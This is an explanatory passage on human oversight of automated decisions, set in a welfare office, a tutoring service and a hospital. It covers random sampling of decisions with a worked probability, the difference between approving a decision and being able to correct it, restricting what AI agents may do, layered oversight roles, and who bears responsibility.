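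Where there are too many decisions, people can review a sample afterwards, as the tutors did. Suppose that a program makes 30,000 decisions a month and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If a reviewer checks n decisions at random and recognises every error, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Suppose an automated system makes 30,000 decisions and 1 per cent of them are wrong. A random sample of 100 decisions has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal that something is wrong. But a reviewer who checked 300 decisions would find only about three of the 300 people who received a wrong one. Sampling works well for improving the program but badly for protecting individuals, who also need a quick way to appeal.

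This calculation holds only if the sample is random. Tutors who used the filter to pick stimulating conversations enjoyed the work more, but they could have missed an error that occurs mainly in dull ones. An employer could assign part of the sample at random and let overseers choose the rest.

The 2026 study draws on Kevin Baum and Johann Laux's distinction between someone whose approval a process needs before it can produce anything and someone outside the process who can correct it. In their view, only the second provides oversight. Requiring a person to approve every decision may therefore look safer without providing oversight. For example, a caseworker who routinely approves every suspension is part of the process rather than a check on it.

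When a system is too complex to judge case by case, people can restrict in advance what it may do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review AI agents that operate software, robots and laboratory equipment. They point out that a takeover button does not prove effective control, and they recommend widening an agent's powers only as far as there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. The welfare office could let its program approve claims and send reminders but never stop a payment. Such restrictions depend on designers foreseeing which actions are dangerous, so they are weakest against unforeseen events. But banning whole classes of action takes less foresight than writing a rule for each situation.

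Gaube and colleagues combine these answers by dividing oversight into layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer checks whether the AI's performance declines over many patients and may retrain it, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining if the system breaks the rules. They want organisations to give each person explicit goals and responsibilities, because when the division of labour is vague, everyone can assume that somebody else is checking.

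People should be responsible for what they have the power to change. In the welfare office, the caseworker can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a payslip she had time to read. Her manager should answer for the target of 120 reviews a day, the analyst for an error that recurs across thousands of claims, and the ministry for the income rule. An inquiry that blames only the caseworker holds her responsible for things that other people had the power to change.

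Moving decisions to designers and analysts can protect claimants better than a hurried check of every case. It can also leave the caseworker with the dullest part of the work, which is the ethical concern. Neither Article 14 nor the tracing condition prevents this, because both are satisfied if suitable people somewhere have enough control. An office could reduce the problem by having caseworkers take turns analysing errors and revising the program's rules. They would then see what became of their corrections, which the tutors had missed most.
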